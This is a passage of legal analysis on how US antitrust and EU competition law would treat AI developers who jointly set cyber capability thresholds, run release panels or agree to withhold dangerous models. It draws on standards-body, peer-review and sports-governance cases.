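In *TruePosition v. LM Ericsson*, TruePosition, which made technology for locating mobile phones that helps emergency services find callers, alleged that Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent had used their chairmanships of 3GPP committees to keep its technology out of the standard for 4G networks. In 2012 a federal judge in Pennsylvania allowed the suit to proceed, including the claim against 3GPP itself. At that stage TruePosition needed only plausible allegations, while Golden Bridge had needed evidence. TruePosition's claim that competitors had abused official positions in the standards body also resembled *Hydrolevel*. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

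### Writing and interpreting a capability threshold

A capability threshold is easier to manipulate than a standard for pipes because nobody can directly observe a model's hacking skill. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of cooperation between the laboratories, points out that a company that helps set a threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model crosses it. A developer that knows roughly how its next model will score could argue for a limit just above that score. The four developers in the hypothetical scheme could reduce this risk by setting the threshold before anyone has test results and giving most of the votes to people who do not sell models, such as security researchers and hospital and power grid operators.

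AI developers would need their own engineers to help write safety standards. The American Society of Civil Engineers, in *Standards and Anti Competitive Behavior the Hydrolevel Case* (2011), considers it ethical for people with a personal interest to help write standards if the committee balances the different interests and everyone discloses their own and takes part in good faith. Those conditions may be enough for a committee that drafts a test. But after *Allied Tube*, a developer would be safer if its employees gave evidence and left the final vote to others.

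Someone also has to interpret the threshold. Suppose the standard covers models that break into a test network in more than half of their attempts. A model may fall below that rate when it works alone but exceed it with extra software tools and more computing power, so the evaluator has to decide which result counts. If a competitor's employee decides this in a private email, the safety body runs the same risk as ASME did, since customers will treat the answer as the body's own. The body could protect itself by sending such questions to a panel without competitors and publishing each question, its author and the answer. A nonprofit evaluator should take these precautions too, because the Court held ASME liable even though it was a nonprofit and gained nothing from the scheme.

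### Tests that suit one kind of model

A standard can favor the products of the companies that wrote it, even if they apply it honestly. A rule might require every developer to be able to cut off a user who misuses a model. Companies that run their models on their own servers could comply easily, but a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could not. The rule has a real safety reason, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. But if all four members of the scheme sold access only through their own servers, the rule would also remove a cheaper type of competitor.

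The members could defend the rule more easily if it named the danger and let developers choose how to prevent it. The boiler code was meant to stop the fuel before the water fell too low, and a device with a time delay could do that. An open-weight developer might likewise remove dangerous knowledge from its model before release. If tests later showed that such safeguards were easy to undo, the committee would have good evidence for a stricter rule. The plastic conduit dispute shows that an unfamiliar product can raise a legitimate concern and still win approval once people know more about it.

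Felstead expects that developers could share an approach to safety and still compete on their comparative advantages. Whether they can depends on how much the standard covers. A common method for testing models' hacking skill leaves developers free to build very different models, but a detailed list of approved training methods could stop them from competing to find safer methods.

### Information for buyers and bans on release

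The four developers could keep their cyber test and drop the promise to withhold models that exceed the threshold. Each would publish its model's score and decide for itself whether to release the model. This would put them in much the same position as the American Petroleum Institute. A developer that disagreed with the test could still sell to anyone it persuaded.

A voluntary standard can still be challenged under antitrust law. Indian Head lost sales even where the National Electrical Code was not law, because so many private firms relied on it. If most large customers refused any model above the threshold, a developer would have good reason to challenge how the committee set it. But the developer would still have to prove harm to competition under the rule of reason, which would be harder if customers had made their decisions independently.

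If the developers instead promised one another not to release any model that failed, they would again have a withholding agreement, no matter how careful the threshold or how independent the evaluator was.

A voluntary test also has a safety problem, because criminals may use the results to choose the model that scores highest for hacking. Developers could publish only a pass or fail, but a failing grade would still show criminals which model to use. For cyber capabilities, a standard that lets each developer decide whether to release its model works only if developers take bad results seriously.

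### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's published remit is to identify best practices and support safety standards, advance safety research, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. The remit gives it no power to approve or block a model. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

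On those terms, the Forum's work on standards looks relatively safe under antitrust law. If the Forum recommends a way to test for hacking skill, each member can adopt the method, change it or ignore it, and a developer outside the Forum can still sell its models. The Forum's information sharing needs separate safeguards, because a report about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model could also reveal when a competitor plans to launch it.

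The Forum's main weakness as a standard-setting body is its membership. The Forum was set up for companies that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, and it defines for itself what counts as a frontier model. The fire protection association had insurers, firefighters and academics among its voting members, and the steel companies still won the vote. A forum of leading developers needs outside reviewers even more, particularly if governments or customers start treating its recommendations as requirements. It should also control who speaks in its name. If a member's employee used a Forum working group to declare a competitor's model unsafe, the Forum could be liable for the statement under *Hydrolevel*.

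The members could ask Congress to turn the Forum's recommendations into law, and *Noerr-Pennington* would protect the request. They would take a much greater risk by enforcing the recommendations themselves. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud computing, and an agreement among them to host only models that followed the Forum's advice would invite a boycott claim like the one in *Radiant Burners*.

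## The procedure owed to a developer whose release is blocked

Under the hypothetical scheme, two rivals can keep a developer's model off the market without giving a reason or deciding by a set date. No general rule of American law forbids private companies to treat another company this way. A blocked developer would have to find a right to fair procedure in a statute, the agreement it signed, or state common law. For about twenty years, a dispute over telephone lines made antitrust law look like another possible source.

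### The broker's telephone lines

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange. They dealt in bonds and unlisted shares, which had no central trading floor, so dealers learned prices by calling one another all day. Silver arranged private telephone lines to several Exchange members, and in the summer of 1958 the Exchange temporarily approved most of the lines. In February 1959, without warning him, it ordered its members to disconnect them. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials told him the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. Silver's side said that one of the firms soon stopped operating.

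In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Exchange had violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by making its members cut their direct phone lines to Silver, a securities dealer. This would ordinarily have been a per se illegal boycott. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to police their members, and the Court accepted that this duty could justify some restraints, but not this one, because the Exchange had not told Silver what he had done wrong or let him answer. The Court did not consider whether the Exchange's reasons, most of which came out during the lawsuit, were good. It explained in a footnote that a judge looking back cannot reliably work out what a fair hearing would have decided.

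Under the reasoning in another footnote, developers who promise in advance to obey a release panel could be treated as acting together when it blocks a release. The Exchange's members had agreed to follow its orders when they joined, long before anyone considered disconnecting Silver, but the U.S. Supreme Court still treated the disconnection as their collective act.

Justice Stewart, joined by Justice Harlan, dissented. He pointed out that a swindler could now collect treble damages from an exchange that had cut him off without a hearing, even if the exchange could prove the fraud. He thought some threats to public confidence might call for swift action before a hearing. He also noted that the dressmakers' guild had run an elaborate system of trials and appeals, and its boycott was still unlawful.

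In *Northwest Wholesale* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court came close to Stewart's view that fair procedure and antitrust are separate questions. Pacific Stationery, a shop expelled from a purchasing cooperative without a hearing, relied on *Silver*. The Court answered that *Silver* had depended on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and that Congress had given purchasing cooperatives no similar duty to police themselves. Antitrust law does not itself require a joint venture to give anyone a hearing, so the lack of one does not make an otherwise lawful expulsion illegal. Holding a hearing also cannot save an expulsion that is illegal per se.

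Fair procedure would not make a bare agreement to withhold models lawful. It could help the developers defend an agreement judged under the rule of reason, where a plaintiff may argue that safety was only a pretext. A written decision by people with nothing to gain from blocking the release is good evidence against that argument, while an unexplained refusal supports it. *Silver* could become important again if Congress told an AI industry body to police its members but did not say how antitrust law applied. A court would then probably expect the body to have given the blocked developer notice and a hearing before accepting that duty as a defense.

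### Fair procedure under state law

California has the best-known common law on this subject, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Its courts first applied a right to fair procedure in the late 19th century, in two cases about people expelled from private organizations, and later extended it to people who had never been members. *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists*, which reached the state's highest court in 1969 and again in 1974, concerned an orthodontist whom the society had refused to admit. The court held that the society had to tell him why it proposed to reject him and give him a fair chance to respond. A written exchange could be enough, and the court did not require anything like a trial.

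In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company* (2000), an insurer had dropped a doctor from its lists of preferred providers under a contract that let it end the relationship without giving a cause. The same court held that such a clause does not remove the right to fair procedure. But the right arises only if the insurer has "a power so substantial that the removal significantly impairs" an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practice in a particular area, according to the passage quoted in *State supreme court rules doctor termination illegal*, a report for health care managers.

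A release body could have that much power over a developer if its members controlled the computing capacity or customers the developer needed. The developer could then argue that a waiver in the scheme's contract did not bind it. A court might be more protective of a single doctor than of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars whose lawyers helped write the contract. A small outside developer that applied for a certificate and had no say in the rules would have a better claim than a founding member.

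Other states may offer developers less protection. Oregon's highest court assumed without deciding that a doctor had a right to fair procedure when a hospital dismissed him. It added that judges should do little more than check that the hospital followed a reasonable procedure and had some evidence of a danger to patients. Judges would probably be just as reluctant to second-guess a model's score on a hacking test. If so, the developer's only real chance to dispute the score would be in the release body's own proceedings.

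### What standards bodies already promise

Circular A-119, a policy document from the White House Office of Management and Budget, describes fair procedure for bodies that write technical standards. It directs federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to rules of their own where practical. To produce such standards, a body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests so that none dominates, follow due process, and offer an appeal. It must also consider objections fairly and seek consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The circular does not bind private companies, but a body that ignores it will find it harder to get agencies to adopt its standards.

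The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers, sets out similar conditions in its *Essential Requirements*. Under its usual test of balance, no single interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on the body that votes on a safety standard. If the four developers in the hypothetical scheme each took a seat on a committee that wrote the cyber threshold, the committee would need at least eight members from outside their industry.

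These rules are better suited to writing a threshold, which can take months and affects everyone, than to deciding about one model. A committee on which a third of the members are competitors may be balanced enough to draft a test, but a developer whose model has failed it will not want even one competitor deciding the consequences.

### Doctors judging a competitor

Hospitals have long used peer review, in which a committee of doctors, sometimes including competitors, examines a colleague's work and can recommend that the hospital withdraw his privileges, meaning his permission to treat patients there. The reviewers need medical knowledge, and in a small town everyone who has it may compete with the doctor under review. Frontier AI has a similar shortage of qualified people without a commercial interest.

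Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a city of about 10,000 people with one hospital. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), he declined to become a partner in the Astoria Clinic and set up a competing practice. Most of the hospital's medical staff worked for the clinic. The clinic's doctors sent him almost no patients, referring them instead to surgeons as far as 50 miles away. They often refused to provide backup coverage for his patients, and also criticized him for having inadequate coverage.

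In 1979 a clinic partner complained about Patrick's care of a patient, and the complaint reached the state medical board. Another partner chaired the board committee that investigated and drafted a letter of reprimand, which the board withdrew after Patrick went to court. Two years later, a clinic surgeon asked the hospital to begin proceedings to end Patrick's privileges, and it did. Patrick got a hearing, but the partner who had made the 1979 complaint chaired the panel. Its members refused to answer questions about their bias. Patrick resigned before they decided, and sued.

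The jury awarded Patrick $650,000, which the trial judge trebled to $1.95 million. An appeals court called the doctors' conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional" but held that Oregon's regulation of peer review made them immune. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because no state official had the power to overturn the hospital's decision. Unlike Silver, Patrick knew the charges and could answer them, but his competitors controlled the hearing, so it did little to protect him.

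Congress had already acted before the Supreme Court ruled, though too late to help the Astoria doctors. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects reviewers on four conditions, which the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets out. They must:

- act in the reasonable belief that they are furthering good health care;
- make a reasonable effort to find out the facts;
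- give the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that are fair in the circumstances;
- reasonably believe, after all this, that the facts justify what they do.

Courts presume that the reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. The Act also describes a hearing procedure that always counts as adequate. The hospital states its reasons and gives the doctor at least 30 days to request a hearing. It then gives at least 30 days' notice of the date and names its witnesses. The case goes to an arbitrator whom both sides accept, or to a hearing officer or panel "not in direct economic competition" with the doctor. The doctor may bring a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence, and afterwards receives a written decision with reasons.

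Reviewers who comply are not "liable in damages" under federal or state law, according to the statute quoted in *Bryan v Holmes*, a federal appeals decision. The doctor can still ask a court for an injunction. UNLV's *Medical Staff Boycotts* explains that the protection covers antitrust claims but not civil rights suits. A hospital can lose the protection for three years if it substantially fails to report its actions against doctors as the law requires.

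The Health Care Quality Improvement Act does not apply to AI developers, and copying its procedure would not give them its immunity. Its rule on competitors is still the most useful part for them to copy. The rule keeps competitors off the hearing panel but lets them raise a complaint or testify. Under such a rule, the surgeon's rivals in Patrick v. Burget could have reported the unattended patient but could not have chaired the hearing.

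### A procedure for a blocked release

A release body could combine these precedents into the following procedure. The dates are illustrative, and day 0 is the day the body first objects to a release.

1. The body publishes a written threshold before anyone tests the model. It specifies which software tools and how much computing power the evaluators may use. A later change applies only to later models.
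2. On day 0 the evaluators give the developer its test results, with enough detail for its engineers to repeat the test and look for mistakes.
3. Competitors withdraw from the decision, as does anyone who owns their shares or has recently worked for them. They may submit evidence, which the developer can answer.
4. An independent panel hears the case by day 7. The body draws its members from a standing list, and the developer may reject one of them.
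5. The panel gives written reasons. It identifies the part of the threshold that the model exceeds and the safeguards that would allow its release.
6. The panel decides by day 10. If it does not, the block ends.
7. The developer may appeal to different panelists, who decide by day 17.
8. The block expires on day 30 unless the panel finds, on fresh evidence, that the danger remains.

Under the hypothetical scheme, a release needs the consent of three of the four members. If the three rivals withdrew, only the developer that wants to release the model would be left to vote, so the panel would have to replace the vote altogether. The members would still choose and pay for the standing list of panelists, and panelists who want more work might avoid offending the majority. Fixed terms and a random draw would reduce that pressure. Some conflicts of interest are less obvious than a job at a rival.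 For example, a security researcher may not want to lose early access to one developer's model.

The written threshold would also matter in the EU, whose Court of Justice objected in 2023 to the International Skating Union's loosely defined power to authorize rival competitions. The panel should also issue its own reasons rather than have a staff member explain them in a letter, because *Hydrolevel* held a standards body liable for what its volunteers wrote in its name.

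### Thirty days out of seven weeks

The periods in the 1986 Act are too long for AI. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many test results into an index of language models' capabilities. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead then changed hands 17 times by July 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

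A 30-day notice period would use up about 61% of a typical seven-week lead. If the next leading model arrived on schedule, the delayed model would lead for 19 days instead of 49. A developer that took the full 30 days to request a hearing and then waited another 30 would lose the whole lead before the hearing began. It could avoid most of the first 30 days by requesting the hearing immediately.

Some models would lose less than these figures imply. The index measures capability, but a model can sell well after a more capable one appears. Many models never lead the index. OpenAI's o1 led for a little over three months, according to Epoch AI, so a 30-day delay would have taken away about a third of its lead. A delay also matters less if the same threshold is holding back competing models.

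The 30-day periods give a doctor time to find a lawyer and prepare, and he can often keep treating patients in the meantime, but a blocked developer cannot sell its model while it waits. The 1986 Act lets the doctor waive the periods. A developer should be able to do the same, so that the body cannot justify delaying a hearing by saying the delay protects the developer.

The release body also needs to act quickly. If it had to hold a hearing before blocking a model, a developer might release a dangerous one first. The 1986 Act lets a hospital suspend a doctor immediately and hold the hearing afterwards when waiting might put someone's health in imminent danger. A hospital may also suspend a doctor for up to 14 days without a hearing while it investigates. A release body with similar powers could stop a model the same day, though a 14-day suspension would use up about 29% of a typical lead.

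Rivals could abuse an emergency power more easily than an ordinary vote, because they would not have to prove anything until later. Three 14-day suspensions in a row would use up 42 of the 49 days. The developer might then win its hearing after a competitor had already released a better model. The Act sets no deadline for the hearing that follows an emergency suspension, so a release body that copied the Act would have to add one.

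Federal courts have rules for a similar risk. When a judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. The party that asked for the order normally has to post security in case the order turns out to be wrong. A release body could let only an independent officer declare an emergency, require the officer to describe a specific and imminent danger, and allow only one suspension for each version of a model. It could also make a rival that requested the suspension post security. Requiring security would discourage false alarms, but it might also discourage an honest warning about a model worth billions of dollars.

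But automatic expiry could let a dangerous model reach the public because the panel was slow or could not agree. In *Silver*, the Court noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission could ask a judge to stop a fraud while an exchange held its hearing. A release body would have more reason to accept strict deadlines if a public authority could similarly ask a judge to stop a dangerous release.

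### Evidence that is dangerous to show

A developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, but the best evidence against a model may be a working attack on a hospital's software. The developer is usually the easiest party to show the attack to, because its own model wrote it. The panel may need to see only a demonstration on an isolated network, and the public doesn't need to see the attack or the demonstration. The New York Stock Exchange raised a milder form of this problem when it argued that giving reasons would expose it and its informants to libel suits. The Court suggested a closed hearing, attended only by the parties and the necessary witnesses. A closed hearing would also keep a developer's release plans from its rivals.

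Secret test questions are harder to disclose. If evaluators hand them over, the developer can train its next version to avoid the answers that failed, without making it any safer. The evaluators could disclose the tasks that decided the case, stop using them, and test the next version on new ones. Replacing the tasks would be slow, since good tests of hacking skill take a long time to build, but otherwise the developer would have to accept the score without being able to check it.

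Sometimes the evidence belongs to a competitor. Suppose Anthropic warns the panel about a Google model because the same training method gave one of Anthropic's unreleased models a dangerous skill. Anthropic will not want Google to learn about the method. In trade-secret cases, American judges often let a company's outside lawyers and experts see documents that its employees may not. British courts go further in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer represents a person's interests but generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with that person. This lawyer can challenge a witness, but may not know enough about the model to spot a flawed experiment.

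The panel could avoid much of this difficulty by letting a rival's secret justify a test but never a block. If the method is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, evaluators should be able to find the skill in Google's model and show Google the result.

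## EU law on private rules that serve a public interest

EU law lets some private bodies defend a restrictive rule by arguing that it serves the public interest. American courts would not let engineers use that kind of argument to defend a ban on competitive bidding, which they said kept bridges safe. The EU exception is named after *Wouters*, a 2002 Court of Justice judgment about Dutch lawyers. A body's rule falls outside Article 101(1) if it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate public-interest aim. The exception does not cover restrictions by object, so AI developers who wanted to use it would first have to show that their veto was not one. A European Commission decision against five German car makers suggests that this would be hard.

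### The agreement on AdBlue tanks

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Car makers can remove much of this gas by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. A car that injects more AdBlue can run cleaner, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, reports that from June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (which includes Audi and Porsche) coordinated the size of these tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged their estimates of how much AdBlue an average car would use during this period.

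The companies had the technology to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. In a statement quoted by DieselNet, the Commission said that by coordinating, they "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on whether to clean beyond the legal minimum. No company had to worry that a rival would advertise a much cleaner car. The Commission made no finding on whether the cars met the emission limits, because competitors can break Article 101 by agreeing to do no more than the law requires.

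The fines came to €875,189,000, as the law firm Portolano Cavallo reported in *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Its immunity saved it about €727 million, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. The Commission cut the fines by 20% because it had never before based a cartel decision solely on a restriction of technical development.

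Article 101(1)(b) lists limiting technical development as an example of prohibited conduct. The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object, so it did not have to prove that anyone would have built or bought a cleaner car. Because the companies settled, the EU courts did not review this reasoning.

Clubic compared the case with the AI developers' proposed slowdown. The developers would be withholding something dangerous rather than something that benefits the public, but they too would be agreeing not to offer customers something they knew how to make.

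The same letter lists joint work that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The car makers had standardized the filler neck so that any AdBlue bottle would fit any car. They had set minimum quality requirements for parts, which each company could exceed. They had also prepared common positions on future legislation, which the department accepted as long as nobody used the discussions to coordinate conduct in the market. The letter does not bind the Commission, but AI developers could copy most of these arrangements. For example, they could agree on a format for reporting dangerous capabilities, or on a minimum level of security against theft that each could exceed. The department's list includes no agreement to limit what a product can do.

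### Lawyers, swimmers, accountants and truckers

In 1993 the Dutch Bar forbade its members to form partnerships with accountants. Two lawyers who wanted to practice with the accounting firms Arthur Andersen and Price Waterhouse challenged the ban. In *Wouters* the Court of Justice upheld the ban, although it agreed that the ban restricted competition and was liable to limit production and technical development. Lawyers and accountants working together could have offered clients new services.

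According to a passage quoted on the European Trade Union Confederation's page *Wouters et.al. v. Algemene Raad van de Nederlandse Orde van Advocaten*, judges must take account of "the overall context" of a body's decision, particularly its objectives. Dutch lawyers had to remain independent of other interests and keep their clients' secrets, while accountants had no comparable duty of secrecy. The Court held that the Bar could reasonably have considered the ban necessary for the proper practice of law. Later judgments made this generous standard more demanding.

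The next of these cases, *Meca-Medina* (2006), concerned a numerical limit for the steroid nandrolone. David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen finished first and second in a long-distance swimming race in Brazil in 1999, then tested positive for the drug. The international swimming federation banned them for four years, which arbitrators reduced to two. The swimmers argued that the limit of two nanograms per milliliter of urine was so low that an innocent athlete could exceed it after eating boar meat. The Court held that neither the limit nor the penalty could go further than fair sport required, but the swimmers lost because they had not shown that the limit was too low.

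A developer could challenge a cyber threshold on the same two grounds. It might show that harmless models regularly exceed the threshold, or that losing its cloud capacity is too severe a penalty for releasing a model early.

*OTOC* (2013) concerned the professional association of Portuguese accountants, which regulated its own competitors in the training market. It required its members to earn training credits every year, reserved some of the training for itself and decided which other organizations could provide the rest. Rival trainers had to apply at least three months before a course began, which kept them from responding quickly to new topics. The Court accepted that the public benefits from well-trained accountants. But the association could have protected quality with clear, objective, non-discriminatory and reviewable criteria that gave rival trainers an equal chance. A three-month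 wait would be longer than the roughly seven weeks that a leading AI model typically stays ahead.

The government's argument in *API* (2014) came closest to that of the American engineers. Italian law set minimum prices for road haulage, using cost figures from a committee made up mainly of representatives of haulers and their customers. The government said that haulers who charged too little would endanger other road users. The Court accepted road safety as a legitimate aim but found that the government had not shown how minimum prices achieved it. The law gave haulers with lower prices no chance to prove that they met every safety rule, and limits on driving hours and checks on vehicles dealt with the danger more directly.

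The Court of Justice, unlike the U.S. Supreme Court in the engineers' case, examined the connection between price and safety and found it too weak. European judges might therefore consider evidence that a cyber threshold prevents attacks, but they would also ask why a developer could not release a model above the threshold after proving that its safeguards worked.

### The judgments of 21 December 2023

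In April 2021, twelve of Europe's leading football clubs announced a new competition called the Super League. FIFA, which governs world football, and UEFA, which governs it in Europe, threatened to exclude participants from FIFA and UEFA competitions. Both organizations earn money from tournaments, and their rules gave them the power to approve or refuse tournaments organized by others.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *European Superleague Company* (2023) that a body that competes in a market and also controls who may enter it has a conflict of interest. Such a body may require prior approval only under criteria that are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. FIFA and UEFA had no such criteria, so their approval rules were a restriction by object and also an abuse of a dominant position, which a separate article of the treaty forbids. The Court stressed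 in its press release that the ruling did not oblige anyone to approve the Super League.

Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court in the case, had reached the opposite result. *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football* explains that he classed the rules as restrictive only by effect and then excused them under *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*. The Court ruled out that justification by holding that the exception does not cover restrictions by object, however worthy their aim.

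The second judgment concerned the International Skating Union, which could ban speed skaters for life if they took part in events it had not authorized. Two Dutch skaters complained to the Commission. The Court upheld the Commission's finding that the rules were a restriction by object, partly because the penalties were severe and the union had wide discretion. The union also required skaters to take disputes to a sports tribunal in Switzerland, whose awards only a Swiss court could review. The Court objected to this because skaters needed access to a court that could apply EU competition law and refer questions to the Court of Justice. In a 2025 case about the Belgian club Seraing, the Court again held that judges in the EU must be able to review such awards.

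In the third case, *Royal Antwerp*, UEFA and the Belgian football association required clubs to include a minimum number of locally trained players in their squads. The case did not involve a power to approve rivals. The Court left it to a Belgian judge to decide whether the rule was a restriction by object. The judge could consider the associations' public-interest arguments under *Wouters* only if it was not.

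Villanueva, who analyzed the three judgments, notes that the Court did not treat sport as a special interest exempt from EU law. The same principles could therefore apply to other industries. The four developers in the hypothetical scheme vote on one another's models without criteria, so their conflict of interest is at least as serious as UEFA's. They could fix this with a written threshold, an independent panel and access to a court in the EU, but they would still need a separate defense for their promise not to release certain models. The Court accepts that football may need prior approval because matches depend on a common calendar and common rules, but an AI developer can release a model without either.

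### Later rulings

The Court soon confirmed that even a body with legal powers cannot use the exception to justify a restriction by object. Bulgarian law let the country's Bar set minimum fees for lawyers. In *Em akaunt BG* (January 2024) the Court treated the fees as price fixing, so the Bar could not defend them by pointing to the quality of legal services.

*FIFA v BZ* (October 2024) arose when the French midfielder Lassana Diarra left Lokomotiv Moscow in a contract dispute. Under FIFA's rules, a club that hired him could become liable for the compensation he owed Lokomotiv, and the Russian association could withhold the certificate he needed to play elsewhere. A Belgian club's offer fell through. The Court accepted that keeping teams stable during a season is a legitimate aim. But the rules restricted clubs' ability to recruit players under contract almost as much as a no-poach agreement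 between the clubs would have. The Court found that the rules appeared to be a restriction by object, which ruled out the exception.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026) is the closest of these cases to an emergency pause by AI companies. Portugal's football league suspended its season in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. On April 7, after a videoconference with the league's president, the first-division clubs announced that none of them would hire a player who ended his contract because of the pandemic. Second-division clubs joined the next day. The competition authority suspended the agreement in May 2020 and ruled in 2022 that it restricted competition by object. The clubs appealed, and the Portuguese court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

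The Court of Justice called the agreement a manifest restriction of competition for players. It said that an event like the pandemic does not by itself justify an exception to Article 101(1), but the Portuguese court had to consider the emergency as part of the context. Without the agreement, rich clubs could have hired their opponents' players before the season resumed and so distorted the remaining matches. The clubs may therefore have made the agreement partly to preserve competition on the field.

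The Court distinguished an aim that helps competition from one that is legitimate but has no bearing on competition. Only the first can help show that an agreement is not a restriction by object. This distinction is bad for AI developers, because preventing attacks on hospitals is a legitimate aim but has no bearing on competition.

Ashurst, a law firm, draws from the judgment that a more obviously harmful restriction needs less analysis of its context. Judges now assess an agreement in this order:

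1. They examine its content, its economic and legal context, and what it aims to do to competition.
2. If it is harmful enough by nature, they treat it as a restriction by object, and only Article 101(3) can exempt it.
3. Otherwise, they ask whether it restricts competition in effect.
4. If it does, the parties can use the Wouters exception by proving that they pursue a legitimate public interest, that the restriction is suitable for that purpose, that nothing less restrictive would work equally well, and that the harm to competition is not disproportionate.

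The Court of Justice left the outcome to the Portuguese court, which had already expressed doubt that the agreement was necessary and proportionate.

### Whether an AI consortium needs a public mandate

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law and concluded that careful design could avoid serious competition problems. They wrote that companies could design an agreement to fall outside Article 101(1) or rely on the exemption in Article 101(3). The article appeared a few months before the car emissions decision and more than two years before the Court held that the Wouters exception does not apply to restrictions by object. Its conclusion still looks sound for standards and other routine cooperation. But an agreement that stops a company from selling a finished model is now much harder to keep outside Article 101(1).

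They also discuss the "assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. Such a promise could require a company to nearly close its business, and they argue that the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify the sacrifice. That may well be a good reason to make the promise, but under *CD Tondela* it does not determine whether carrying out the promise restricts competition by object.

The exception does not formally require a public mandate. The Dutch Bar had legal power to regulate its members, but the Court has also considered the exception for the rules of FIFA and UEFA, which are private associations under Swiss law. In *CD Tondela* the Court extended the exception to any form of coordination between an association and its members, rejecting the argument by the Commission and the Portuguese authority that only an association's formal rules could qualify.

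An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could therefore probably invoke the exception for an agreement among its members. Four developers who signed a private contract without an association's backing would be less certain to qualify, because the Portuguese clubs had acted with their league's endorsement.

A recognized public role would still help. When the Court considered whether the clubs' agreement was a restriction by object, it refused to equate the agreement with rules a sports association makes under powers recognized by public authorities. In *API*, the industry committee could not claim to act for the public because the law gave it no adequate public-interest criteria. A government that wanted to strengthen an AI safety body could write such criteria and keep the final decision for itself.

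Without a mandate, developers would have to explain why private companies should do the work of a regulator. Three Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a currency dealer that competed with them, and argued that it was operating in Slovakia without a license. In 2013 the Court held that this was irrelevant, because enforcing the law is a task for public authorities. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk across the EU. Developers that feared a rival's model could send the Commission their evidence. To justify blocking the model themselves, they would need to show that officials could not act in time.

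### Whether a veto is a restriction by object

The developers' best precedent is *Wouters*, since the Court upheld a rule it had described as limiting production and technical development. They could also argue that frontier AI is unusual, and that a short pause after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face gives every developer time to check whether its own models could do the same.

There is a stronger case that the hypothetical scheme is a restriction by object. In *CD Tondela* the Court listed agreements to limit production capacity among the cartels most harmful to competition, and judges need to examine the context of such agreements only briefly. The Court added that agreements excluding competitors from a market can also be restrictions by object. The scheme has elements of both kinds of agreement, because it combines a promise to withhold models with a vote by rivals.

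A public purpose did not help Ireland's beef processors, who agreed in 2002 to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter. A study for the government and the industry had found that the country had too many slaughterhouses, and the processors that stayed open were to compensate those that closed. The Court held in 2008 that the agreement was a restriction by object, even if the processors only wanted to rescue their industry from a crisis.

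The developers would have to show that their agreement helps competition. They might use David Lawrence's argument that preventing a catastrophe increases output. The Portuguese clubs had a more direct argument, since football matches lose their meaning if one team can buy its opponents' best players mid-season. AI developers don't depend on each other in the same way, because OpenAI can sell its own model even if Google's next one is unsafe.

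A court would therefore very probably treat the rivals' vote as a restriction by object. An automatic ban on models above a fixed threshold would remove the rivals' discretion, but it would still limit what customers could buy and would probably count as a restriction by object too.

### A narrower rule

The four developers would have a better chance if they restricted access to a dangerous function but left the model on sale. Suppose they agreed that no member would let unidentified users run automated attacks on outside computer systems. Each could sell its model for every other purpose and offer the attack function to security firms after checking who they were. A member could use a different safeguard that proved equally effective. No member would vote on another member's model, and the rule would lapse after six months unless outside experts found that the danger remained.

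This resembles the car makers' minimum quality requirements more than their agreement on tank sizes. The developers could still compete on capability, price and the quality of their safeguards. A court might well conclude that such a rule restricts competition only by effect, if at all. That conclusion is not certain, because competitors would have agreed to withhold a function that some customers wanted.

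If the exception were available, the developers would have to prove each of its conditions. Preventing cyberattacks would easily count as a legitimate aim. It would be harder to show that the rule was suitable for that aim, because companies outside the agreement could offer the same function to anyone. If a similarly capable open-weight model were already available to download, the rule might inconvenience honest customers without stopping many criminals.

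The developers would also have to explain why each could not adopt the safeguard alone. They could answer that companies checking users' identities lose business to those that do not, and that this pressure might lead all of them to drop the checks. Records of lost sales or of safeguards weakened under competition would support that answer. If several developers already checked identities without an agreement, a judge would have good reason to think the agreement unnecessary.

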